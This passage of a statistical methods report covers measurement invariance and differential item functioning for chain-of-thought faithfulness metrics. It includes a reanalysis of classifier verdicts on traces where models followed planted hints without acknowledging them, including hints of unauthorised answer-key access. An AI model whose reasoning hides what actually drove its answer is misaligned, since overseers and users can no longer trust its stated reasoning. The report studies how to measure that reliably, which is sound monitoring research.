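At the scalar step, the χ² test rejects equal intercepts (p = 0.003), and so does the 0.002 limit. Chen's rule doesn't, because although the CFI falls by exactly 0.010, the RMSEA rises by only 0.008. A stricter reader might stop at the configural model, because its χ² is significant (p = 0.011). Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have neglected to test that model properly.

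Putnick and Bornstein found that tests reporting indices such as the CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. These indices may be more lenient than χ², but researchers may also prefer to report whichever index passes. It is therefore best to choose the rule in advance and publish χ², df, CFI and RMSEA for every model, so that readers can apply their own criteria. Luong's (2024) tutorial, *Measurement Invariance Testing Using Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Alignment Optimization*, includes a completed preregistration that covers these decisions.

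### A constructed example with four indicators

The numbers in this example are invented. One model produces 300 arithmetic traces and 300 ethical traces, each on a different question. In both domains, the four indicators have the same loadings and error variances, and faithfulness has a variance of 1. Scores are in arithmetic standard deviations.

| | Truncation | Dots | Inserted mistake | Gradient share |
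|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ethical average minus arithmetic average | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Difference divided by loading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

If all the intercepts were equal, all four numbers in the bottom row would equal the difference in average faithfulness. The gradient share doesn't match this pattern. The fit values below are roughly what a sample of this size would give.

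| Model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA | Δχ² (df) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 4.9 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.027 | | Accept |
| Metric | 8.2 | 7 | 0.998 | 0.024 | 3.3 (3) | Accept |
| Scalar | 31.4 | 10 | 0.960 | 0.084 | 23.2 (3) | Reject |
| Scalar, except gradient share | 10.1 | 9 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 1.9 (2), against metric | Accept |
| Strict, with the same exception | 14.6 | 13 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 4.5 (4) | Accept |

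The scalar model fails on every criterion. To find the indicator responsible, the analyst lets one intercept at a time differ between domains. Freeing the gradient share's intercept lowers χ² by 21.3, while freeing any other lowers it by at most 3. Analysts would typically conclude that the gradient share is biased against ethical traces and that ethical reasoning is half a standard deviation more faithful than arithmetic.

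The χ² test can detect smaller shifts in larger samples. With 3,600 independent traces per domain, a shift of 0.10 in the gradient share's intercept would give about the same Δχ² as the shift of 0.35 does here. The CFI would fall by about 0.003, which is within Chen's limit but exceeds the stricter one.

### How the anchor fixes the scale

Faithfulness has no natural unit or zero point, so the analyst has to set them, often by choosing an anchor metric and treating its loading and intercept as equal in every domain. In the constructed example, the choice of anchor reverses the conclusion.

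| Anchor | Ethical faithfulness minus arithmetic | Indicators whose intercepts seem to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, dots or inserted mistake | +0.5 | Gradient share (−0.35) |
| Gradient share | −0.2 | Truncation (+0.56), dots (+0.49), inserted mistake (+0.42) |

Both rows reproduce the observed averages exactly, and each needs only one extra number to do so. In the top row, that number is the gradient share's shift. In the bottom row, it is 0.7, because each of the three shifts is 0.7 times the indicator's loading. Fit statistics therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts.

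The bottom row could be right, because answers to near-even dilemmas can change by chance, and this raises the score on any probe that draws a new answer. Truncation, dots and inserted mistakes all draw a new answer, but the gradient share doesn't. The top row is plausible too, because long, discursive ethical answers would lower the gradient share. To test for chance changes, the researcher can subtract the share of answers that change on a simple redraw. If the three positive differences then turn negative, chance changes caused them.

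An anchor can also hide a failure completely. If the study had left out the gradient share, the other three indicators would all show ethics as 0.5 more faithful, and the scalar test would pass whether or not chance had raised all three. When every item shifts in the same direction, the model can treat the shift as a true difference between groups. This may explain why, when the differences between groups were uniform, fit in Chen's simulations did not worsen steadily as fewer items were invariant.

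The same thing can happen with loadings. If a domain's yes-or-no questions halve the loadings of every probe that changes the reasoning, the metric test will pass and faithfulness will seem to vary less in that domain. Adding more probes of the same kind won't help, so the indicators should include at least one that uses a different method.

Finally, the way an analyst sets the scale of faithfulness can create a false difference in loadings or attribute a real one to the wrong indicator. Suppose truncation's loading is 0.8 in arithmetic but 0.4 in ethics, and the other three loadings are the same in both domains. If the analyst uses truncation as the anchor, setting its loading to 1 in both domains, the loading for dots will be 0.875 in arithmetic and 1.75 in ethics. Truncation will look stable, and the other three loadings will seem to have doubled. If the analyst instead sets the variance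 of faithfulness to 1 in both domains, a true difference in that variance will look like a difference in loadings. The remedy is to fix the scale in one domain only and use the loadings held equal across domains to set it in the others. The overall test of equal loadings then gives the same χ² whichever anchor the analyst chooses, but the choice still affects which indicator's loading appears to differ.

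The average indicator can also serve as the anchor if the loadings are required to average 1 and the intercepts to sum to zero. Braeken and van Laar use this scale in *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a set of Items* to compare three texts that children read aloud. The χ² test firmly rejected equal loadings across the texts, yet the loadings were off by only about 4% on average, and the children's estimated mean hardly moved from 68 words a minute. Researchers can therefore use this scale to see whether a statistically significant difference is large enough to matter. But the average is a good anchor only if the shifts cancel out. In the faithfulness example, it would put ethics 0.37 ahead, which is wrong under both accounts.

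### Why questionnaire cut-offs may not carry over

Most simulations used to set the cut-offs model questionnaire data, in which items typically have moderate or high loadings and answers are spread across a scale. Faithfulness scores, however, often cluster near 0 or 1, and probes may be much noisier than well-tested questionnaire items.

Noise strongly affects the CFI because the index compares a model's misfit with that of a baseline in which nothing correlates. Halving all four loadings in the constructed example would reduce the baseline's χ² − df from about 537 to 37. The same shift in the gradient share would then lower the CFI by more than 0.3 instead of 0.04. A cut-off of 0.010 therefore allows different amounts of bias for strong and weak indicators.

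A straight-line model can be misleading when scores are bounded. Suppose the true relation in both domains is the same S-shaped curve, score = 1 / (1 + e^−η). Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.1 at a score of 0.12. If arithmetic traces cluster around 0.5 and easy commonsense traces around 0.12, the straight-line model will produce very different loadings, which will look like a metric failure even though the metric treats both domains identically.

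Strict invariance is even less realistic for these scores. If a truncation test uses five independent cuts, and each changes the answer with probability p, the sampling variance of the score is p(1 − p)/5. This variance is 0.050 when p is 0.5 and 0.018 when p is 0.1. Domains with different average scores will therefore almost always have different error variances.

For yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint, it makes more sense to model the probability of a yes:

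P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a_g(η − b_g)]),

where a_g is the indicator's discrimination in domain g, which plays the part of a loading, and b_g is its difficulty, the level of η at which a yes becomes as likely as a no. The analyst can still compare nested models with a likelihood-ratio test, but as Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, point out, changes in CFI and RMSEA are not available for binary items under standard maximum-likelihood estimation. That leaves the test most sensitive to sample size. In their data from 29,449 students in 14 countries, it overwhelmingly rejected both metric and scalar invariance for 17 questions about civics.

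A researcher can avoid borrowed cut-offs by simulating traces from the planned probes, with the same number of cuts and similar averages. Simulating a metric that works identically everywhere shows how much the fit indices change by chance, and adding a known shift shows what size of bias the test can detect.

### A rule based on rank correlation

Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* is the closest thing to a ready-made tool for this problem, though the project built it for scores of circuits rather than chains of thought. The project page gives the factor model and the same hierarchy of levels, but the accompanying script is simpler. It scores circuits on several tasks, such as subject–verb agreement, and on several sources of prompts, then checks whether the circuits rank in the same order each time.

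| Rank correlation between groups | Reading |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Strong invariance, so comparisons across groups are valid |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Partial invariance, so only the order is comparable |
| Below 0.7 | Violation, so the metric means different things |

The top category is too broad. Suppose every score in one domain equals 0.3 plus half the score in the other, as in these invented scores for three equally faithful pairs.

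| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First domain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second domain | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The intercepts differ by 0.3, and the loading in the second domain is half as large as in the first. As a result, circuit A seems more faithful in the second domain and circuit C seems less faithful, although neither has changed. Comparisons across domains still pass the rule, because the rank correlation is exactly 1. A rank correlation can't detect differences in intercept or loading like these because it ignores the distances between scores.

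The instrument also includes a DIF analysis for absolute scores, with a recommendation to investigate if more than 20% of items are flagged. This analysis might catch the problem if only some prompts behave differently. If all the prompts shift alike and the matching variable comes from those same prompts, the analysis is likely to miss it, as the scalar test can.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a metric works differently across domains either. If the scores in each domain have a reliability of 0.6, two perfectly comparable domains will have a correlation of only about 0.6. The circuits may also truly differ in which tasks they handle faithfully. With few circuits, the rank correlation also changes in large steps. If two rankings of five circuits match except that two neighbours are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. If the swapped circuits are two places apart, it is 0.6.

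The rule's result is equally unreliable for published chain-of-thought scores. Ye and colleagues' NLDD scores cover only three models, and a reanalysis gives a rank correlation of 0.5 between logical deduction and arithmetic, which counts as a violation. This result depends on two models whose arithmetic scores were 96.1 and 96.7. If those two swapped ranks, the correlation would be 1, which would count as strong invariance.

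Mechanistic Validity rightly warns that the instrument can't establish that a metric measures faithfulness in particular, but even the paper's claim about comparability is too strong. A high rank correlation supports a narrower conclusion, that a ranking from one domain is likely to hold in the other. That may be enough for someone choosing between models.

### When there are few models

In the model layout, where each model is one respondent, a study may have too few models for the standard tests. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had this difficulty with a questionnaire that language models answered about their own behaviour. The CFI was 0.528 for the strict factor model and 0.646 for a more flexible one, both far below what analysts usually accept. Contreras relied instead on how well the loadings replicated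 between two halves of the data, using Tucker's congruence:

φ = Σ(a_j × b_j) / √(Σa_j² × Σb_j²),

where a_j and b_j are indicator j's loadings in the two halves. A value of 0.95 or more counts as equivalent, and all five factors passed.

The same statistic, congruence, could compare loadings between arithmetic and ethics, but it is a weak test. If the four loadings in arithmetic are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and truncation's loading falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in ethics, congruence is still 0.96. If all four loadings halve, it is 1. Congruence also ignores intercepts. Replicating the factors doesn't show what they mean. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour.

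A study with only a dozen models will usually do better to use the trace layout.

### Bayesian approximate invariance

Exact equality may be too much to ask when many parameters differ slightly. Van de Schoot and colleagues describe a compromise in which each difference between intercepts comes from a normal distribution around zero:

τ_j1 − τ_j2 ~ N(0, σ²).

The method assumes that the differences are small and centred on zero. With σ² set to 0.01, the analyst expects about 95% of them to be within 0.2 of zero. This prior pulls the estimated differences toward zero, though the data can still move them away from it, so the results depend on the analyst's choice of σ². A single shift of 0.35, like the gradient share's, fits the assumption poorly because it would be 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

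Van de Schoot and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 500 people with a true difference of 0.50 on the latent variable. In the conditions below, all four intercepts were higher by the same amount in the second group.

| Difference in every intercept | Estimate with full invariance | Estimate with approximate invariance (σ² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
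| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 2.62 | 2.50 |

They recommend approximate invariance when there are many small differences, but in this table it removes almost none of the bias. The shared shift looks like a difference between the groups, so the model is unlikely to assign it to the intercepts. Small shifts in opposite directions should cause less bias, but the simulation didn't include any. The method worked well when two of the four intercepts differed by 1.00 and the analyst loosened only those two, with σ² = 0.5. The estimate was then 0.50, but the analyst had to know which two items to loosen.

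More groups also pass approximate tests than exact ones. In *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which uses the European Social Survey, exact scalar invariance held for 37 combinations of country and survey year, and approximate invariance held for 73. The approximate test allows more comparisons partly because its standard is more tolerant, so the result isn't evidence that all 73 averages are comparable.

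### The alignment method

Comparing every pair of domains takes six comparisons for four domains and 378 for 28. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* warns that repeated comparisons produce false alarms, and that a CFI limit of 0.01 may be too strict when there are many groups.

The alignment method avoids testing equality one parameter at a time. It starts from the configural model, with faithfulness scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every domain, and then looks for the means κ_g and variances ψ_g that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible. For each candidate, it converts the configural estimates λ⁰ and τ⁰ as follows:

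λ_jg = λ⁰_jg / √ψ_g

τ_jg = τ⁰_jg − κ_g × λ⁰_jg / √ψ_g

None of these conversions affects how well the model fits. To choose among them, the method adds up a penalty for every difference x between two domains' loadings or intercepts, with more weight on larger groups. The penalty is

f(x) = (x² + ε)^¼,

where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.0001. It rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so the method prefers a few large differences to many moderate ones.

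In the constructed example, the loadings are already equal, so only the intercepts matter. If ethics is 0.5 more faithful, the intercept differences are 0, 0, 0 and 0.35, and the total penalty is 0.89. If ethics is 0.2 less faithful, the differences are 0.56, 0.49, 0.42 and 0, and the penalty is 2.20. The method therefore chooses the first solution, which has the lower penalty, and attributes the remaining difference of 0.35 to the gradient share.

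This is wrong if chance answer changes raised the other three scores. Muthén and Asparouhov quote a warning about such cases. When most indicators shift by the same amount and a minority don't shift, alignment treats the majority as invariant and the minority as non-invariant. The method assumes, in effect, that most parameters are close to equal, which can't be tested from the scores.

As a rule of thumb, Muthén and Asparouhov suggest trusting alignment when no more than 25% of the parameters differ, and they recommend a simulation when more do. In their civics data, 22% differed, averaged over loadings and thresholds (the binary counterpart of intercepts). The constructed example is also within the limit, because only one of its eight loadings and intercepts seems to differ. But that count comes from the alignment itself. If chance answer changes are responsible, the true count is three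 of eight, or 38%, which is high enough to need a simulation under the rule.

Larger samples improve precision but don't solve this problem. In simulations with 60 groups, satisfactory results required about 1,000 people per group and no more than 20% of parameters differing. For four domains of 300 traces, a researcher should simulate the planned design, including a case in which all the probes that redraw answers shift together, and should also repeat the alignment, leaving out one family of probes each time. If removing the gradient share or the answer-changing probes reverses the order of the domains, the order depends on the choice of probes, and the study can't establish which domain is more faithful.

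## Testing single probes and judges for differential item functioning

Factor models need several indicators of the same latent variable, but many faithfulness studies have only one or two. A hint test, for example, gives a single yes or no for each trace. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis suits these studies because it tests one indicator at a time. It compares traces that seem equally faithful but come from different groups, and checks whether the indicator's results differ by group.

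### Comparing like with like

The researcher first chooses the indicator to test, such as a judge's verdict on whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. They then choose a matching variable to stand in for faithfulness, which nobody can observe. In a school test, the matching variable is usually the pupil's total score. For traces, it could be another judge's verdict or the total of several probes. The researcher then sorts the traces into strata by matching variable and compares the indicator across groups within each stratum.

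Without matching traces on faithfulness, a true difference in faithfulness between domains can look like a fault in the indicator. Suppose a judge passes 90% of highly faithful traces and 30% of the rest, in both arithmetic and ethics. If 80% of arithmetic traces and 40% of ethics traces are highly faithful, the judge passes 78% in arithmetic and 54% in ethics. The judge has no DIF, because its pass rate at each level of faithfulness is the same in both domains. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call an overall difference like this one "impact" to distinguish it from DIF.

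The most common test for a yes-or-no indicator is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss as a way to study test items. In each stratum, let A and B be the numbers of passes and fails in one group, C and D the passes and fails in the other, and N the total. The pooled odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N),

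where Σ adds up the strata. An α of 1 means no DIF on average. An α of 2 means that the odds of passing, which are passes divided by fails, are twice as high in the first group among matched traces.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts this ratio to what it calls the delta scale:

delta = 2.35 × ln α.

ETS's own formula has a minus sign because it puts the groups in the opposite order. DIF counts as large if the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. A delta of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9.

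Logistic regression gives more detail. If P is the probability of a pass, M is the matching variable, and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, then

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃MG.

If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of faithfulness. This is uniform DIF, which resembles a difference in intercepts. If β₃ is not zero, the odds ratio changes with faithfulness. This is non-uniform DIF, which resembles a difference in loadings. The analyst fits the model with M alone, adds G, then adds MG, and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether each addition improves the fit. The third model can detect non-uniform DIF that the Mantel–Haenszel ratio misses. That ratio averages over strata, so it can be close to 1 when the indicator favours one group at low faithfulness and the other at high faithfulness.

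The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias. An indicator may show DIF because it also measures a second property, and the researcher has to decide whether that property is part of faithfulness.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

The best published data for this test come from Young's March 2026 comparison of classifiers. It covers the 10,276 traces in which one of 12 open-weight models switched to the answer that a hint suggested. Every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong option, according to Young's companion paper on the dataset. The hints differed in where the suggestion came from: a Stanford professor, the model's own answer in an earlier conversation, tags in the question's metadata, an automated grading system, or unauthorised access to the answer key.

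The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with phrase matching alone, 82.6% with the pipeline (phrase matching plus a panel of three language models), and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. Phrase matching uses 38 text patterns, with separate ones for each kind of hint.

| Source of the hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
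| Earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

Kappa measures how far the pipeline and Sonnet agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The low value for the professor hint is less informative than it looks, because the pipeline passes 97.3% of traces and Sonnet passes 53.9%. With those pass rates, kappa can't exceed 0.064 even if every trace that Sonnet passes also passes the pipeline. All but two of them do, so nearly all the disagreement on this hint comes from the pipeline being far more lenient.

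Young traces the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. If a model mentions that it chose C in an earlier conversation, then works through a calculation and chooses C again, the patterns count the mention, but Sonnet tends to treat the calculation as the real reason. With metadata hints, Sonnet sometimes counts responses that the patterns don't. If a model writes that an answer fits the expected format, no pattern matches, but Sonnet may take the phrase as an indirect reference to the hint.

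The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90). These figures are hard to reconcile with Young's companion paper, which describes the rankings as stable across the two classifiers.

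Qwen's fall shows how DIF between hints can distort a comparison of models. Sonnet passed 96.4% of Qwen's traces with grading hints but only 24.2% of those with professor hints, so Qwen's average under Sonnet depends heavily on how often each kind of hint changed Qwen's answer.

The published pattern-only rates are inconsistent. The rates by model average 74.4%, as reported, but the rates by hint average about 82%. Both sets cover the same traces, so one must be wrong. The reanalysis below uses only the counts for the pipeline and Sonnet, which add up.

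### An odds ratio from the published counts

In this reanalysis, the pipeline is the indicator, Sonnet's verdict is the matching variable, and the professor and grading hints are the groups. Young published the counts but did not analyse them for differential item functioning.

| Sonnet's verdict | Hint | Pipeline passes | Pipeline fails | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Professor | 883 | 54 | 94.2% |
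| Unfaithful | Grading | 313 | 318 | 49.6% |
| Faithful | Professor | 1,095 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Faithful | Grading | 1,968 | 230 | 89.5% |

The odds ratio is (883 × 318) / (54 × 313) = 16.6 among traces that Sonnet judged unfaithful and (1,095 × 230) / (2 × 1,968) = 64.0 among those it judged faithful. The strata contain 1,568 and 3,295 traces, so the pooled ratio is

α = (883 × 318/1,568 + 1,095 × 230/3,295) / (54 × 313/1,568 + 2 × 1,968/3,295) = 255.5 / 12.0 = 21.3.

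The delta is 7.2, almost five times the threshold for large DIF. The pipeline passed 97.3% of professor traces. It would have passed 71.1% if its pass rates had matched those for grading traces with the same Sonnet verdict.

Without matching, the odds ratio drops to 8.5 because Sonnet judged fewer professor traces faithful, which partly hides the pipeline's leniency towards them.

If the traces were independent, the 95% interval for α would run from about 15 to 30, but they aren't, because the same questions and models recur. Even a design effect of 16, as in the earlier example with 300 traces per model, would widen the interval to about 6 to 80, so clustering can't plausibly explain a ratio this large.

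Logistic regression gives a similar result, with an odds ratio of 18.8 for the group term. It is unclear whether the DIF is also non-uniform. The likelihood-ratio test for the interaction gives p = 0.02, but a Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, gives p = 0.06. The uncertainty arises because only two professor traces passed Sonnet and failed the pipeline. If there had been six, the odds ratio in that stratum would have been 21, close to the ratio in the other stratum.

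Repeating the calculation to compare each hint with the grading hint shows that the professor hint is the most extreme case, but not the only one.

| Hint compared with grading | Odds ratio, Sonnet unfaithful | Odds ratio, Sonnet faithful | Pooled | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 16.6 | 64.0 | 21.3 | 7.2 |
| Stolen answer key | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Earlier answer | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
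| Metadata | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −2.4 |

A Mantel–Haenszel check would not flag the hint about an earlier answer, which has a delta of 0.3. But among traces that Sonnet judged unfaithful, the pipeline passed 63.7% with this hint and 49.6% with grading hints. Among traces that Sonnet judged faithful, it passed 77.5% and 89.5%, respectively. These differences run in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in the pooled odds ratio. The interaction in the logistic regression is almost seven standard errors from zero, which is clear evidence of non-uniform DIF unless clustering is very severe. The pipeline separates faithful from unfaithful traces less well for this hint, meaning that the hint has a smaller loading.

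The pipeline's design probably explains much of this. According to Young's companion paper, Sonnet and the panel of three models received the same prompt to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, whereas the patterns pass any trace that mentions the hint. The professor patterns match ordinary phrases, such as an expert believing something, that a model will use whenever it discusses the hint, while the metadata patterns match technical terms that a model can easily avoid. The pipeline therefore applies a different standard to each hint before the trace reaches any language model.

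Truncating the reasoning and changing which text the judge reads could also cause DIF between domains. The panel received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, while the median reasoning text from OLMo-3-7B was 3,818 tokens long, or around 15,000 characters. The panel would therefore miss more acknowledgments in a domain with long chains. A keyword search found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A study that judged reasoning in arithmetic but explanations attached to final answers in ethics could find a large gap between the two domains from that difference alone.

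Hint types aren't domains, so none of these ratios shows how the pipeline would behave in arithmetic or ethics. All the questions are also multiple choice. Young has released the verdicts on individual traces, so a researcher could split them by subject. But the 300 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, cover 57 subjects, or about five questions per subject. Five questions would yield roughly 100 influenced traces across all the models and hints, and those traces would be heavily clustered. Combining related subjects would help, but it would make the domains vaguer.

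### When the matching variable has the same fault

The worked example assumes that Sonnet applies one standard to every hint. Without this assumption, we can use the same counts to test Sonnet instead, treating it as the indicator and matching on the pipeline's verdict. Among traces that the pipeline passed, Sonnet passed 55.4% of those with professor hints and 86.3% of those with grading hints. The pooled odds ratio is 0.19 and delta is −3.9. The pipeline may be too lenient with professor hints, Sonnet may be too strict with them, or both may be true. We can't tell which from these counts because we have only two classifiers and no outside standard.

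Random errors by Sonnet are a less likely explanation. If Sonnet's errors were random, its lower pass rate for professor traces would mean that those traces really are less faithful on average. Imperfect matching would then leave them slightly less faithful than the grading traces in the same stratum, so the pipeline should have passed fewer of them, but it passed far more.

A systematic shift in Sonnet's standard is harder to rule out, because language-model judges do change how strictly they judge from item to item. *Rating the Raters* (2026) models each judge's overall severity and adds a term, μ, for each combination of judge and item. A positive μ means the judge is more severe on that item than its overall severity predicts. In annotations of hate speech, the largest disagreements with humans suggested that language models read the severe items on the rubric more literally than people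 did, but applied the overall label more broadly. A judge of faithfulness could similarly be strict about deference to a professor and lenient about gaming a grader. Testing for this requires several judges, ideally including some humans.

Matching on a total score makes the comparison less dependent on any one indicator, but it is circular, because the total includes any bias in the probes being tested. Suppose that, at equal faithfulness, five probes differ between ethics and arithmetic by the invented amounts below, in log odds. Matching on the total roughly subtracts the average difference from each probe.

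| True shifts of the five probes | Average | Apparent DIF after matching on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, the analysis flags the right probe but underestimates its shift and makes the other probes look slightly biased. In the middle row, it flags the only sound probe. In the bottom row, every probe is biased towards ethics, but the analysis detects nothing because the matching variable absorbs the whole shift, which then looks like greater faithfulness. Choosing an anchor in a factor model raises the same problem.

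Iterative purification is the usual remedy. The analyst matches on the total of all the probes, flags those with large DIF, and recalculates the total without them. They then retest every probe against the new total, and repeat until the same probes are flagged two rounds in a row. This works in the top row. A shift of 0.8 is a delta of 1.9, so the fifth probe is removed, the average shift of the remaining four is zero, and the next round gives the correct values. In the middle row, purification makes the results worse because it removes the sound probe. The average shift of the remaining four is 1, so they now appear unbiased and the sound probe appears to be biased by −1. In the bottom row, purification has no probe to remove.

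Simulations and practice at ETS support the same conclusion. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, finds that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can reduce it when some items favour one group and others favour the other. When the DIF is balanced in this way, the total is already roughly fair, and removing items may upset the balance or leave a shorter, noisier total. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also reject the common assumption that purification always makes the results more accurate. Zwick still recommends purification when nothing is known about the pattern of DIF.

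That advice comes from educational tests, which have dozens of items written by different people for different topics, so most items are likely to be sound. A faithfulness study may have only five probes, and three of them may redraw the answer. Those three would all have the same problem in ethical dilemmas, where the model is nearly indifferent between answers. Purification can help with one faulty probe, but not with a fault that most of the probes share.

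### Languages, domains and equal ability

Dhar and colleagues, who studied mathematics and general-knowledge questions in several languages, doubt that matching on ability makes sense for language models. Classical DIF analysis requires groups that can be equated on ability, and they argue that equating them is ill-defined when language itself affects how well a model performs. If a model does worse in Swahili, it may have less ability in Swahili, or the Swahili questions may be harder. For most of the study they therefore compare how questions rank in difficulty across languages, without matching.

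They also ran a DIF test, using anchors instead of matched abilities. For the mathematics benchmark, they used 63 anchor questions to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested the other 187. On average, 48.3% of the tested questions showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from about 34% for the most similar language to 63% for Swahili and Telugu. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 in log odds, or a delta of about 2.7. On the general-knowledge benchmark, an average of 31.8% of the tested questions showed significant DIF, and 69% did for Swahili.

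These rates exclude the most stable quarter of the questions, which served as anchors. If no anchor shifted, about 36% of all 250 mathematics questions would show DIF. Some of the shifts may also come from the statistical model, which gives every question the same discrimination. When models are weaker in one language, a question that sharply separates strong from weak models will seem to have become harder there, even if it hasn't changed. This is a real possibility because Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination varies a great deal. Still, shifts this large and common are a reason to expect individual probes to behave differently across domains, where the questions are not translations of each other.

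Using anchors doesn't resolve the original objection. If translation made every Swahili question harder by the same amount, the ranks would not change, the anchors would shift too, and the analysis would treat the shift as lower ability in Swahili. The test can show which questions shifted more than the anchors, but not whether the anchors themselves shifted.

For domains, part of the objection seems too strong. DIF analysis is designed to compare groups with different averages, so it can be used even if arithmetic reasoning is more faithful on average than ethical reasoning. Matching an arithmetic trace with an ethical one is also meaningful, because once the researcher has fixed a definition of faithfulness, such as whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer, the same definition applies to both.

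A researcher needs evidence of faithfulness that the domain doesn't distort, and can't get it from the scores being tested. The domains must also overlap in how faithful their traces are. If nearly all arithmetic traces are highly faithful and nearly all ethical traces are not, few pairs can be matched for faithfulness, and the result will depend on unusual traces from each domain.

Unlike languages, domains have no translated questions in common, so DIF in a truncation test could come from the probe or from the particular questions. Using at least two datasets per domain would help, because if truncation results shift by a similar amount in two collections of dilemmas with different formats, the subject matter is a more likely cause than the wording of one collection.

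Researchers have begun to use DIF analysis on language models. For example, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies it to model families on benchmarks. No published study appears to have used it to compare a chain-of-thought faithfulness metric across domains.

### The analysis for four domains

Such a study could test six indicators from the constructed data table earlier in the report: two judges' verdicts on the hinted runs and the four scores for the runs without hints. Arithmetic can serve as the reference group for the other three domains.

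| Indicator | Matching variable | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's verdict | The other judge's verdict | Mantel–Haenszel, then logistic regression |
| Truncation, dots, inserted mistake | Total of the other three scores, each standardised | Ordinal logistic regression |
| Gradient share | Total of the three probes that change the reasoning | Linear regression with the same terms |

The judges and the other four scores have separate matching variables because acknowledging a hint and depending on the reasoning may be different properties. Ordinal regression suits the three probes that change the reasoning because each counts how many of five answers changed. *Differential Item Functioning* describes lordif, an algorithm that combines ordinal regression with purification and replaces the total with an estimate from an item response model.

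A noisy matching variable can make a fair indicator appear to show DIF. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.75, a score of 0.6 implied a faithfulness of 0.67 in arithmetic and 0.57 in ethics. Matching on that score would pair arithmetic traces with less faithful ethics traces, so a fair indicator would seem to favour arithmetic. Repeating the probes reduces this problem. The researcher should also simulate fair probes with the planned reliability to see how much false DIF the design produces.

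Each regression also needs terms for the question and the model, and the judges' regressions need one for the kind of hint. A second analysis with chain length and difficulty added is worth running. If the DIF then disappears, those features are plausible causes. The report should still include the first result, because a user who compares raw scores across domains will be comparing traces of different lengths and difficulties.

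Six indicators, three comparisons, and separate tests for uniform and non-uniform DIF make 36 tests. Even if every indicator were fair, a 5% threshold would produce 1.8 false flags on average, and an 84% chance of at least one if the tests were independent. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* makes the same point about school tests: when the flag rate is near 5%, most of the flags may be false positives. A stricter threshold removes some of them but misses more items with real DIF.

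The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dhar and colleagues use, is a reasonable compromise. It limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p at rank i ≤ (i / number of tests) × 0.05.

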